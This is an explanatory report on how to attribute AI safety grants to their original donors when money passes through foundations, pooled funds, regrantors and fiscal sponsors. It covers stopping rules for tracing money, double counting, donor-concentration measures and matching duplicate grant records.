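# Attributing AI safety grants to their original donors when the money passes through intermediaries

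## How AI safety money passes through intermediaries

AI safety is research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropy pays for much of it, and the money often changes hands more than once before anyone spends it. A grant's original donor is the person, company or public body whose own wealth or revenue funded it, as determined by a stated rule for where to stop tracing the money. An intermediary is any organization that receives money from a donor or another intermediary and passes some of it on.

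Most of the field's visible funders are intermediaries. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the nonprofit grantmaking platform Manifund that was last updated on November 1, 2026, lists thirteen funders in its main table. At least nine of them grant, or advise on, money that somebody else gave.

### The kinds of intermediary

The field's largest funder by far works through an advised foundation, which holds a donor's money and relies on a separate organization to choose the grants. The foundation, Good Ventures, belongs to Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has no staff of its own, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it across all causes, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a talk with Tuna at Stanford's center on philanthropy. Staff at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open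 Philanthropy, investigate and recommend the grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several entities that award the grants its staff recommend: a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organization and the Good Ventures Foundation. Most of the staff work at two other entities, which make no grants. Grantees evidently find this confusing, because Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* opens with the question of why a grant is coming from an entity with a different name.

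A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the charity legally controls the money once the donor has contributed it, and the donor keeps advisory privileges over where it goes. In practice, the charity nearly always follows the donor's advice. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99% of the grants it has recommended, to donor-advised funds and other entities, were eventually approved. But public records name the charity as the payer. Coefficient Giving uses accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, so a grant that its staff chose can look like a gift from a community foundation in California. Unlike a grant from the Good Ventures Foundation, a grant from either account counts as public support when the IRS tests whether the recipient is a public charity.

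Pooled funds combine several donors' money and make grants from the total. The Long-Term Future Fund was one of the oldest in the field. EA Funds, the program that ran it, counts more than 820 grants totaling just under $35m between 2017 and the fund's closure in August 2026. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which takes donations of any size. It argues that small donors should give through a fund because they rarely hear about less visible projects, cannot compare thousands of applications, and would bear nearly the full cost of paperwork on each grant. Pooling makes money harder to trace because no dollar in the pool belongs to a particular donor. Pools also pay into other intermediaries. The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7m left when it closed, and Manifund reports that roughly $0.9m of this went to seed the Transformative AI Fund and most of the rest went out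 through Lightcone Commons.

In a regranting program, selected people receive a budget of someone else's money to grant at their own discretion. Manifund runs the best-known one in AI safety and reserves a veto over its "regrantors'" decisions. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that thirteen regrantors gave away $2m in 2025, and asks donors to contribute 5% to the platform's operating budget. For each grant, Manifund publishes the regrantor, the recipient, the project, the amount and the regrantor's reasons, but its list of these public details does not mention the donor behind the budget. Since 2026, Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* has invited people with at least $50,000 to give to become regrantors of their own money, so the regrantor named on a grant may also be the original donor.

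Some organizations help decide where grants go without holding the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects applications, has independent assessors evaluate them, and helps donors decide where to give. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Funding lists put SFF in the same column as foundations that write checks, although strictly the money does not pass through this process. But SFF also has a donor-advised fund under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and it started in 2019 with about $2m from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, runs a similar process for a larger group of funders and charges 5% on top of the grants.

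Many chains end with a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that legally receives and holds money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Projects need sponsors partly because two other kinds of intermediary, donor-advised funds and private foundations, commonly require recipients to be public charities, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*. Ashgro is a sponsor that specializes in AI safety. A project that joins it legally becomes part of Ashgro, the project lead becomes an Ashgro employee, and Ashgro typically keeps 5% to 10% of the project's revenue. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) points out that sponsors differ in how much they oversee a project and restrict its use of funds. A sponsor seldom picks projects the way a funder does, since they usually arrive with their own money or the prospect of it. SFF's grant table shows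 this arrangement unusually clearly because each row gives the source of the money, the project and the receiving charity. One 2026 row lists $29,000 from Tallinn and $121,000 from Moskovitz for the website AISafety.com, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. A list that kept only the receiving charity would show $150,000 going to Ashgro.

Other charities do their own work and also make grants. BlueDot Impact trains people for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6m over three years as general support in 2025. According to Manifund, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m by November 1, 2026, almost all of them that year. General support can pay for courses or grants, so neither organization's records show how much of the $25.6m BlueDot passed on as grants. According to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the charity runs its own research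 programs and also acts as fiscal sponsor for outside teams, charging about 7% of what they spend. A payment to Convergence Analysis may therefore be for its own researchers or for an outside team.

### One gift and three records

In a hypothetical example, a donor gives $10m to a pooled fund. The fund keeps $1m for staff and running costs and grants $9m to a fiscal sponsor for a research project. The sponsor takes a $0.5m fee and passes $8.5m to the project. Everyone involved publishes an accurate record.

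| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Kept by the recipient before passing money on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Pooled fund | $10.0m | $1.0m |
| Pooled fund | Fiscal sponsor | $9.0m | $0.5m |
| Fiscal sponsor | Project | $8.5m | none |
| Sum of the records | | $27.5m | $1.5m |

The gross total is the sum of all recorded grants, including grants from one intermediary to another. Here it is $27.5m, more than three times what the project received. The net total counts each dollar only once. It is $10m if money is counted when it leaves the donor and $8.5m if it is counted when it reaches the project. The two intermediaries kept the $1.5m difference, and anyone calculating a net total has to decide whether to define "AI safety funding" to include it.

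The size of the error depends mainly on how many times the money changes hands, and fees have little effect on it. If the fund and the sponsor had charged nothing, the three records would have added up to $30m for a gift of $10m. The gross total can therefore rise in a year when donors give nothing extra. Something similar happened in September 2026, when Coefficient Giving handed its program of career-transition grants to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Money that used to go directly from Coefficient Giving to individuals now passes through BlueDot first, so a database that collects both organizations' grants will hold two records of it instead of one.

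Real chains can also have missing records. Under Ashgro's model, the project is legally part of the sponsor, so the last payment is internal bookkeeping and may leave no public record. The record of the first payment can be missing too if the donor is anonymous. Someone compiling grants who finds only the middle record will report $9m, which differs from both the amount the donor gave and the amount the project received.

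### Three uses of the same records

People use grant records to find out how much money the field received, who gave it, and how concentrated the funding is among donors. The hypothetical chain of grants must be treated differently for each purpose.

The $8.5m payment alone is enough to calculate how much the field received, because it is an endpoint grant. An endpoint grant goes to an organization or person that will spend the money and not pass it on. A compiler can therefore drop the two earlier records and never learn the donor's name.

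That shortcut misidentifies who paid, because the remaining record lists the fiscal sponsor as the payer, and the sponsor supplied none of the money. To correct this, the compiler has to take the donor's name from the first record and attach it to the $8.5m.

Concentration takes more again, because it depends on what else the donor paid for. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares of all donors, and it runs from near 0, for many small donors, to 1, for a single donor:

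- Four donors who each give 25%: 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.
- One donor who gives 70% and three who give 10% each: 0.70² + 3 × 0.10² = 0.52.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same index, which is four for the upper line and about two for the lower. Squaring weights large shares more heavily, so the index is sensitive to mistakes about the biggest donor, while mistakes about small donors barely affect it.

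Suppose the donor in the chain also gives $8.5m directly to a second project, and these two projects are the entire field. The field then has four records, and the result depends heavily on how a compiler handles them.

| Treatment of the records | Total | Who appears to have paid | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up every record | $36m | Donor 51%, pooled fund 25%, fiscal sponsor 24% | 0.38 |
| Keep endpoint grants, credit whoever made the last payment | $17m | Donor 50%, fiscal sponsor 50% | 0.50 |
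| Keep endpoint grants, credit the original donor | $17m | Donor 100% | 1.00 |

Crediting each endpoint grant to its last payer removes double counting and gives the right total, but it doesn't trace the money to its source. The field still appears to have two independent funders when it has one. If that donor lost interest or money, both projects would lose their funding together, and readers of the cleaned-up data would have had no warning.

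### Why the question matters now

Chains of intermediaries are becoming more common. In 2026, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund opened, BlueDot began making grants at scale, and SFF ran its first round for more than one funder. When EA Funds launched its new fund, it said it expected far more money to reach the field in the coming years, much of it from fortunes made in AI.

In August 2026 Manifund announced Trace, a database that then tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from over 700 funders. By November 1 it tracked $3.5 billion from over 800. Trace uses many funders' own records, and Manifund enters a best-guess lump sum for funders that don't report their donations. A database like this includes the same money at several steps as it passes through intermediaries, unless someone matches the entries, and a lump sum with no named recipients is hard to match to other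 entries.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that "some of the funding may repeat between rows", and gives as examples Coefficient Giving's donations to BlueDot and the grants that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund, makes through Manifund. It adds that the repetition "shouldn't substantially change the big-picture numbers".

The claim that little money is counted more than once can be tested, and it looks plausible at first sight for the field's total. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's account on Manifund shows $1.75m of grants in 2025. That is close to 30% of everything Manifund moved that year, but small in a field where the largest funder gives hundreds of millions a year. It is less certain that all the repeats together would be small, because the warning includes only the examples its editors thought to mention.

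According to Manifund, Moskovitz is the source of most of the money Coefficient Giving grants, $29.03m of the $63.13m that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and part of the first round of Lightcone Commons. No money repeats between these three rows, but a reader who took each row for an independent funder would count Moskovitz three times.

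## Deciding who counts as the original donor

Every donor got the money from somewhere, so tracing needs a stopping point. Dustin Moskovitz's fortune began as shares in Facebook, Facebook earned its revenue from advertisers, and the advertisers earned theirs from customers. Tracing that far back would make a list of AI safety donors useless, but stopping too soon would mean crediting a community foundation with a gift that somebody else made. The compiler should write down the stopping rule before sorting any records, because changing the rule from row to row can produce almost any ranking of donors.

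### Four tests

There are four plausible rules:

- The wealth test: follow the money back through every gift and grant to the first person, company or public body that did not receive it as a gift or grant. A foundation that its donor still controls counts as part of the donor. Investment gains count as the wealth of whoever controlled the asset while it grew.
- The ownership test: name whoever held legal title to the money just before the endpoint grant.
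- The decision test: name whoever could have sent the money to a different project without anyone else's agreement.
- The withholding test: start at the source of the wealth, move toward the project, and stop at the first party that could still prevent the next payment. "Next payment" means the next grant of the same kind, not one that somebody has already promised.

The withholding test has to be applied in a set direction along the chain. Almost anyone in the chain can refuse to pass money on, so the test would otherwise identify several original donors for the same grant.

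Suppose a donor gives $200,000 to a charity's regranting program, and a regrantor uses $50,000 of it to fund a project. The money came from the donor, who can decline to renew the budget next year. The charity owned the money when it paid the project, and the regrantor decided where it went. Any of the three could therefore count as the original donor, depending on whether the test is who supplied the money, who owned it at the time of payment, or who chose the project.

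The wealth test is the best default for a table of who gave what, because adding another organization between donor and project does not change the answer. The ownership test is the easiest to apply, since public filings identify the payer, but the result mostly reflects which legal entity was convenient to use. The decision test is useful for counting how many independent judgments go into the field's grants. The withholding test is the right one for working out what would happen if a donor left, and it sometimes gives a different answer from the wealth test.

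### Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and the couple behind them

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna hold two of the three seats on the Good Ventures Foundation's board, according to Good Ventures' *Governance*. Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, holds the third. The couple also hold two of the four seats on the board of each of Coefficient's two staff entities, and Tuna chairs both boards, according to Coefficient Giving. Under the wealth test, the couple, the foundation and Coefficient count as one donor when the money comes from Good Ventures. Under the ownership test, they can count as several donors, depending on which entity awards the grant.

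It is harder to say who decides. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and did not at first fully feel the urgency that Coefficient's AI safety staff felt. The couple funded the work anyway because they trusted the people closest to it. So staff judgment shaped the AI safety grants, although the couple could have refused them.

There is less doubt that Good Ventures can withhold the next payment. GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Coefficient began as a project, had not expected Coefficient's support to continue past 2025, but Coefficient renewed it, partly because Good Ventures had more assets available. That money was for global health. Good Ventures also pays for most of Coefficient's AI safety work, so its plans can raise or lower that budget too.

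Moskovitz also appears without Tuna as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so the compiler has to decide whether the spouses are one donor or two. Tuna treated the two of them as a single source when she spoke to Stanford PACS of donors "beyond Dustin and me". One entry per household is the sensible rule unless there is evidence that the spouses give from separate fortunes. The compiler can keep the name on each grant in another column.

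Coefficient's other donors do need separate entries. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", but that has begun to change. In a press release about the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100m from other donors in 2024. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger (2026) reported over $200m from other donors in 2025, out of a total of over $1 billion. In September 2026, Coefficient announced that it had hired a managing director to expand its advisory work for major donors.

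Other donors therefore supplied roughly a fifth of the 2025 total, but their share of Coefficient's AI safety money could be well below that. The $1 billion covers every cause Coefficient works on, and the two large multi-donor funds it names as examples are for reducing lead poisoning and speeding up economic growth. Manifund counts about $409m of AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025. A fifth of that would be about $80m, so other donors may have supplied much less. Since November 2025 each cause has had its own fund that other donors can join, with a page listing the contributors who agree to be named. That page is a better place to start than the overall fraction.

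Operating costs complicate attribution further. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page from before the name change, said that Tuna and Moskovitz covered the organization's operating costs as well as most of its grantmaking. So when an outside donor funded a grant, the couple paid the people who found it. The outside donor is still the grant's original donor, but the grant also depended on the couple's money.

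### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is almost never the original donor, because its funders pay for the grants it recommends. According to SFF, its assessors may support applications outside the funders' stated priorities and sometimes do, but the funders still make the final choice. SFF's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* describes an early round in which the funders adjusted the amounts themselves before deciding what to give.

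SFF's funders can withhold only the money that has not yet been paid out, as a case from October 2026 shows. SFF withdrew a recommendation after learning of public statements by the recipient that it found objectionable, and announced that the funders would not pay the rest of the grant. The recipient had already received a "speculation grant", a faster kind of SFF grant that one person can approve from a budget.

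The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran rounds with more than one funder before 2026, although Manifund describes the 2026 Main Round as the first. SFF's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists six recommenders and two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The 2020 announcement lists Tallinn, McCaleb and SFF itself, but SFF's starting money had come from Tallinn through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), so the wealth test probably reduces those three funders to two. In the round covered by SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), twelve recommenders, twice as many as in 2021, worked for Tallinn alone.

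Tallinn's move from BERI to SFF also shows the problem with crediting intermediaries. BERI said it understood that Tallinn would keep sponsoring grants through other organizations, and SFF took over some of his giving to organizations. A table of intermediaries would show one funder leaving the field and another entering it, even though the donor was the same.

### Longview Philanthropy

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on reducing risks from advanced AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* explains that clients can either make grants directly to organizations Longview recommends or pay into Longview's funds. A client who grants directly passes all four tests, if we disregard any foundation or donor-advised fund in the client's name. Longview is then neither a donor nor an intermediary, because it never receives the money.

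In the funds, by contrast, contributors supply the money but Longview decides how to spend it. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, this private fund raised $20m in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1m to 18 organizations at Longview's discretion. Longview Philanthropy's *About* states that donors cannot direct or approve its evaluations. Contributors can withhold further gifts, but the roughly $8.9m left in the fund would have paid for another seven months of grants at the average rate of $1.2m a month, ignoring running costs.

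Most lists give Longview a single row that combines both kinds of giving. Manifund's figure for Longview in 2025 is $60m, several times what the Frontier AI Fund paid out in its first nine months. A compiler who credits all $60m to "Longview" treats an unknown number of clients as one donor, and may also double-count grants that a client reported separately.

Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support* (2024) records a recommended grant of $15.2m for Longview's own operating costs. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Tuna and Moskovitz, so the couple probably paid much of the cost of advising other donors. Those donors are still separate sources of grant money, but the advice they receive is less independent of the largest donor than a list of their names would suggest.

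### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In 2021 the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin made a large, unconditional gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants. Part of the gift serves as an endowment. According to the institute's *Finances*, it spent $46.2m in 2025, including $26.7m in grants to charitable organizations. It did little fundraising that year and covered the rest of its spending from the funds that act as its endowment.

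Here the wealth and withholding tests give completely different answers. Buterin is by far the institute's largest donor, so much of the money it spent in 2025 was probably once his. But he has no role in its decisions and cannot take back an unconditional gift. If he lost interest in AI safety, next year's grants could still go ahead. The institute owns the money, and its five-member board decides how to use it and could stop spending it.

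Under the wealth test, a historical account of who paid for the field should still credit Buterin, up to the amount he gave. Gains on the endowment since 2021 count as the institute's own wealth. So does any money it spends beyond the original gift, unless that money came from another donor. The institute has other donors and has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014. A compiler who cannot separate the sources can credit "Buterin, through the Future of Life Institute" and state the assumption. A table about future risk should list the institute as its own source.

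The Future of Life Institute gives two explanations for its independence. It tells prospective donors that a diversified income protects it from the interests of any one donor, while its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* attributes its independence to Buterin's single large donation. Both can be true, because an organization with many donors can survive losing one, and an organization that already holds an unconditional gift does not need the donor's continued approval. A concentration index based on the wealth test reflects only the first kind of protection.

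Tallinn has donated to the institute and is one of its five directors. He cannot decide alone where its money goes, so the decision test should not treat the institute and SFF's funders as the same donor.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit whose wealth is almost entirely a stake in the company it controls. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the for-profit OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 the shares were worth about $140.2 billion and the warrant $26.8 billion.

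Under the wealth test, tracing stops at the Foundation. The Foundation is not an intermediary for OpenAI, because the company does not give it the money for each grant. The money comes from the Foundation's own stake in the company, which grew while the Foundation's predecessor controlled the company. People did donate to the original nonprofit, founded in 2015, but it would be absurd to credit them with $167 billion of later growth. Tracing also stops at the Foundation under the ownership, decision and withholding tests, because its board can approve or refuse grants and the company cannot overrule it. The Foundation also appoints every member of the company's board.

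Even though the tests agree, the Foundation is not necessarily independent of OpenAI. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and one of the seven was due to leave that board within a year. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake is worth, and that the Foundation funds its philanthropy from that stake.

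A fall in OpenAI's share price would not soon force the OpenAI Foundation to stop its grants. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, reports about $41 million in grants for 2025 and $1 billion in approved commitments over the eight months to December 2026. These figures cover all causes. One billion dollars is about 0.6% of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

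The compiler should list the Foundation as an original donor and enter OpenAI in a "linked to" column, because some recipients turn down grants over such links. Longview, for example, refuses money from frontier AI companies, from their founders and board members, and from foundations those people control. A grantee with the same rule would need to know who sits on the Foundation's board and could not tell from the donor's name alone.

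### Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, people pay into a common pot and one of them, drawn at random, recommends where all of it goes. Each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* gives the example of a person who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot and has a 1% chance of winning. Past participants have helped advise on pots of up to $2m. Lotteries appeal to donors because only the winner has to spend time on research, while everyone's expected influence stays the same.

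Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into that pot. Under the wealth test, there are 100 donors with 1% each, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Under the decision test, if the charity accepts the winner's advice, there is one donor and the index is 1. No other common arrangement produces such a large difference between the two tests. The charity that runs the lottery owns the money. Entrants cannot withhold it once they have paid, but they can each stay out of the next lottery.

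The wealth test works better here, because the winner supplied only 1% of the money and may never direct a pot again. A compiler who finds the winner's name on a $100,000 grant should replace it with the entrants' names, or list the entrants as a group if their names are missing. Some lotteries have a guarantor. When the Centre for Effective Altruism took over the lottery in 2017, the researcher Paul Christiano guaranteed the $100,000 pot, so the entrants may not have supplied all of it.

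### Does a regrantor who decides freely count as a separate source?

Regranting reverses the lottery: many people direct money that may have come from one donor. Some readers will object that crediting the donor then hides diversity that really exists. The argument runs as follows:

1. A funding source is independent if nobody else's judgment determines which projects it supports.
2. Regrantors choose projects by their own judgment.
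3. Different regrantors make different choices.
4. Therefore ten regrantors are ten independent sources, even if one donor pays for them all.
5. A table that credits the donor shows one source, so it understates the field's diversity.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Manifund can veto grants but promises to "strongly defer" to its regrantors' judgment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who received a budget for SFF's speculation grants, wrote that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute "in any way I see fit". About 40 people now hold such budgets, which total about $20m.

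The third premise is partly true. Manifund's first ten regrantors for 2025, announced when it had raised $2.25m, worked at organizations as different as Google DeepMind, the evaluator METR and the AI Futures Project. Manifund looks for people who cover different places and subjects, and mostly avoids people who already make grants. But it made an exception for one regrantor who also makes grants at Longview, so treating each program as a separate judge can count the same person's judgment twice. Regrantors also follow one another. Manifund recounts that after Evan Hubinger backed the research group Timaeus, two others added money on the strength of his endorsement, which may have been sensible but means the three assessments were not independent.

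Manifund calls regranting "a decentralizing force, seeding new independent orgs", and contrasts this with talent gathering inside AI companies and large charities that are good at raising money. This claim is about who receives money, so it can be true of a program with a single donor and isn't evidence that the program has many.

The first premise is flawed because it defines independence by judgment alone. A regrantor who can choose any project still doesn't control whether they will have a budget next year. Manifund lets donors support the whole program, raise the budgets of regrantors they trust, or nominate new ones. A donor who dislikes a regrantor's choices can let those grants stand and give elsewhere next time.

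Regrantors who share a donor can still judge projects independently. Suppose an unusual project has a 20% chance of convincing any one regrantor. If ten regrantors judge it independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, whether or not they share a donor. If they all copy the first to decide, the chance is 20%.

Suppose any donor has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If one donor pays for all ten budgets, there is a 10% chance of losing them all at once. If ten unconnected donors pay for one budget each, the chance of losing them all in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The average loss is a tenth of the money in both cases, but a total loss is far more likely with a single donor, and passing that donor's money through more regrantors does not reduce the risk.

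The objection is right that a table of donors leaves out how many people choose the grants. A field with one donor and forty regrantors who choose grants independently is less likely to overlook a good idea than a field with one donor and one program officer. The reply is also right that all forty would lose their funding if the donor stopped giving. Crediting regrantors as donors would show how many people choose the grants, but it would hide their dependence on a single donor.

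A dataset can include both the original donor and the person or team that chose the grant, each in its own column. The Astralis Foundation, a UK grantmaker, pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, but one organization chooses the grants. A regranting program may show the opposite pattern, with one donor and many people choosing grants. A self-funded regrantor's name goes in both columns.

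### A table for deciding whom to credit

The second column gives the original donor under the wealth test, which is the default for attribution. Readers can use the last column to judge how exposed the field is to one donor's departure. If the donor's name is missing, the entry should be "unknown", because naming the intermediary would wrongly identify it as the original donor.

| What the records show | Original donor | Legal owner before the endpoint grant | Who decides | Who can withhold the next payment |
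|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foundation that its donor controls, with outside advisers | The donor, one entry per household | The foundation or another paying entity | The donor, often following the advisers | The donor |
| A recommendation process that holds no money | Each funder, for the amount that funder pays | The funder, or the funder's foundation or donor-advised fund | The funder, after recommendations | The funder |
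| A client's direct grant on an adviser's recommendation | The client | The client, or the client's foundation or donor-advised fund | The client | The client |
| A discretionary fund with several contributors | The contributors, by share | The charity that holds the fund | The fund's managers | The contributors, once the fund's reserves run out |
| A regrantor with someone else's money | The donor behind the budget | The charity that runs the program | The regrantor, subject to any veto | The donor behind the budget |
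| A regrantor with their own money | The regrantor | The charity that runs the program | The regrantor, subject to any veto | The regrantor |
| A charity spending an old, unconditional gift | The giver, up to the amount given | The charity | The charity's board | The charity's board |
| A foundation that lives on its stake in a company it controls | The foundation, with the company in a "linked to" column | The foundation | The foundation's board | The foundation's board |
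| A donor lottery | All entrants, by contribution | The charity that runs the lottery | The winner, subject to the charity's approval | Each entrant, for the next lottery only |

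## Matching records of the same money, including money held by fiscal sponsors

After choosing a stopping rule, the compiler has to find out which records describe the same money. Two records are duplicates if they describe a single payment, such as a grant that appears both on a funder's website and in its tax filing. They are linked if they describe successive payments of the same money, such as a donor's gift to a pooled fund and the fund's grant to a project. The compiler should delete one of two duplicate records but keep both linked records, because the earlier payment is the evidence of where the later one came from.

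### The pairing procedure

1. Make a table of names. Give each legal entity one row with its spellings, former names and tax number, and add the projects it has hosted, with dates.
2. List every organization that appears both as a giver and as a receiver.
3. For each of them, put the grants it received next to the grants it made. Also put each funder's own list next to any other list that includes that funder.
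4. Compare possible pairs on amount, date, purpose and legal recipient.
5. Mark each pair certain, likely or unresolved, and write down why.

The table of names comes first because a computer search can miss a match when only the spelling differs. The full grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has three grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, with the receiving charity listed as "Centre for Effective Altruism", "Center For Effective Altruism" and "Effective Ventures Foundation USA". Tax numbers would show which of these names belong to the same legal entity. The same list supplies several names for step 2. The Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Manifund and Longview Philanthropy all received money through SFF and also make or advise on grants. The Future of Life Institute appears as a recipient in 2020 and as a donor in 2023 and 2024.

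Matching amounts are good evidence that two records describe the same money if the amount is unusual, but weak evidence if it is round. SFF's Initiative Committee, a small group that makes grants without waiting for applications, has 28 entries for 2024, five of them for exactly $500,000. Two of those five are for the Collective Intelligence Project. One went to the project's own legal entity for general support, and the other to Radicalxchange Ltd. for a specific program. A compiler who matched on project name and amount would merge these two separate grants into one.

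The same set of entries also has the opposite problem. Two rows, identical in every column, each record $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn to the Center for Applied Rationality for Jacob Lagerros to prototype hardware controls on AI chips. They could be two installments or one payment entered twice, and the list doesn't include enough information to tell which.

A grant's date and amount can also match different records. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund had applied to SFF for $1–1.5m. SFF's list has two grants to the fund that year, $675,000 in the first round and $1,417,000 in the second. The second grant fits the amount requested, but the first fits the date of the application. The first is the more likely match, since applicants often get less than they ask for.

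| Two records | What agrees | What differs | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, a careers charity: $12,000 through Lightspeed Grants, and $12,000 in SFF's full list | Donor, amount, legal recipient, purpose | The program that made the grant | Certain |
| A lab at the Australian National University: $32,000 in SFF's 2024 announcement, and $480,000 in SFF's full list | Donor, round, legal recipient, purpose | Amount | Certain |
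| Long-Term Future Fund: its application for $1–1.5m, and SFF's grant of $675,000 | Both organizations, date | Amount | Likely |
| Jacob Lagerros: two entries of $100,000 | Everything | Nothing | Unresolved |

There are two records of the 80,000 Hours grant because Tallinn funded grants through several programs in 2023. A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) table from that year's round has separate columns for Tallinn's money through Lightspeed Grants, through SFF and through Survival and Flourishing Corp, plus one for the Future of Life Institute's money. The $12,000 appears only in the Lightspeed column, but SFF's full list puts it under the SFF round, so anyone who adds a list of Lightspeed grants to SFF's list will count it twice.

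The two Australian records match, but their amounts differ because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes speculation grants before its main round and then counts them as part of the round's recommended total. In the 2024 announcement, SFF recommended $32,000 for the lab, which had already received $480,000. The full list gives the larger figure. Seven recipients in the announcement had received more than the round recommended, by about $0.85m in total, which is the difference between the $19.01m that SFF recommended and the $19.86m that it expected to be distributed. For this round, the full list is therefore the better record of what recipients got.

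Software can handle some of the comparison. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant data, automatically checks its records against their sources. Its page *Grant to Foresight Institute* (2026) shows a $175,000 grant confirmed with 95% confidence because the grantee and the amount appeared in a copy of SFF's list. This is a good way to catch copying errors, but it cannot catch duplicates in the source, so both of the identical $100,000 entries would pass.

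### Fiscal sponsors in grant records

If a grant appears under the sponsored project's name in one list and under the fiscal sponsor's name in another, it looks like two grants. Listing grants only under the sponsor's name makes the sponsor look like a large recipient.

Fiscal sponsorship can make a charity look like a larger recipient than it is. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is the receiving charity for seven entries in SFF's 2026 Main Round, totaling $3.02m before matching pledges. Only $549,000 of that, or 18%, is general support for the charity itself, and nearly half is for the Oxford China Policy Lab. FAR AI, a research organization, is also a sponsor on a smaller scale. It was the receiving charity for $963,000 in SFF's 2024 round, but $580,000 of this was for the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between scientists from different countries.

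Grants for the Safe AI Forum are also hard to find by searching for its name. In the same year, the Initiative Committee gave $500,000 for the dialogues directly to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two more grants to the institute for the dialogues, worth $450,000 together. Someone who searches for "Safe AI Forum" will find only the $580,000 that went through FAR AI, and would also have to search for the institute's legal name to find the other $950,000.

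In 2024, SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, with the Centre for Effective Altruism USA as the receiving charity. The fund is itself an intermediary, so the compiler has to look for its grants too. According to Manifund, the fund put about $2m into the first round of Lightcone Commons in 2026. Tallinn also contributed to that round, so his money may have reached it by two routes. But the payments were two years apart and the fund could have spent the $530,000 on something else by then, so the link is unresolved. A compiler who saw only the charity's name would not look for this link, because a grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism could just as well be for the centre's own work, like the $12,000 for its AI events team in SFF's 2026 list.

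Tax filings make the problem worse. US charities report their larger grants on Form 990, an annual public return, under the name of the legal recipient. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute gave $162,000 to AI Impacts, a research project whose receiving charity was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SFF's list has both names. The Future of Life Institute's filing should list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as the recipient, with AI Impacts appearing only if it was mentioned in the description of the grant's purpose. Someone compiling grants from both documents would see $162,000 to AI Impacts in one and $162,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the other.

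The same charity can be a sponsor in one record and the sponsored organization in another. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,032,947 over two years to Founders Pledge, "executed through" the Centre for Effective Altruism. In several of SFF's rounds, Founders Pledge is the receiving charity for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The table of names therefore needs to record each organization's role separately for each grant, because a permanent label would sometimes be wrong.

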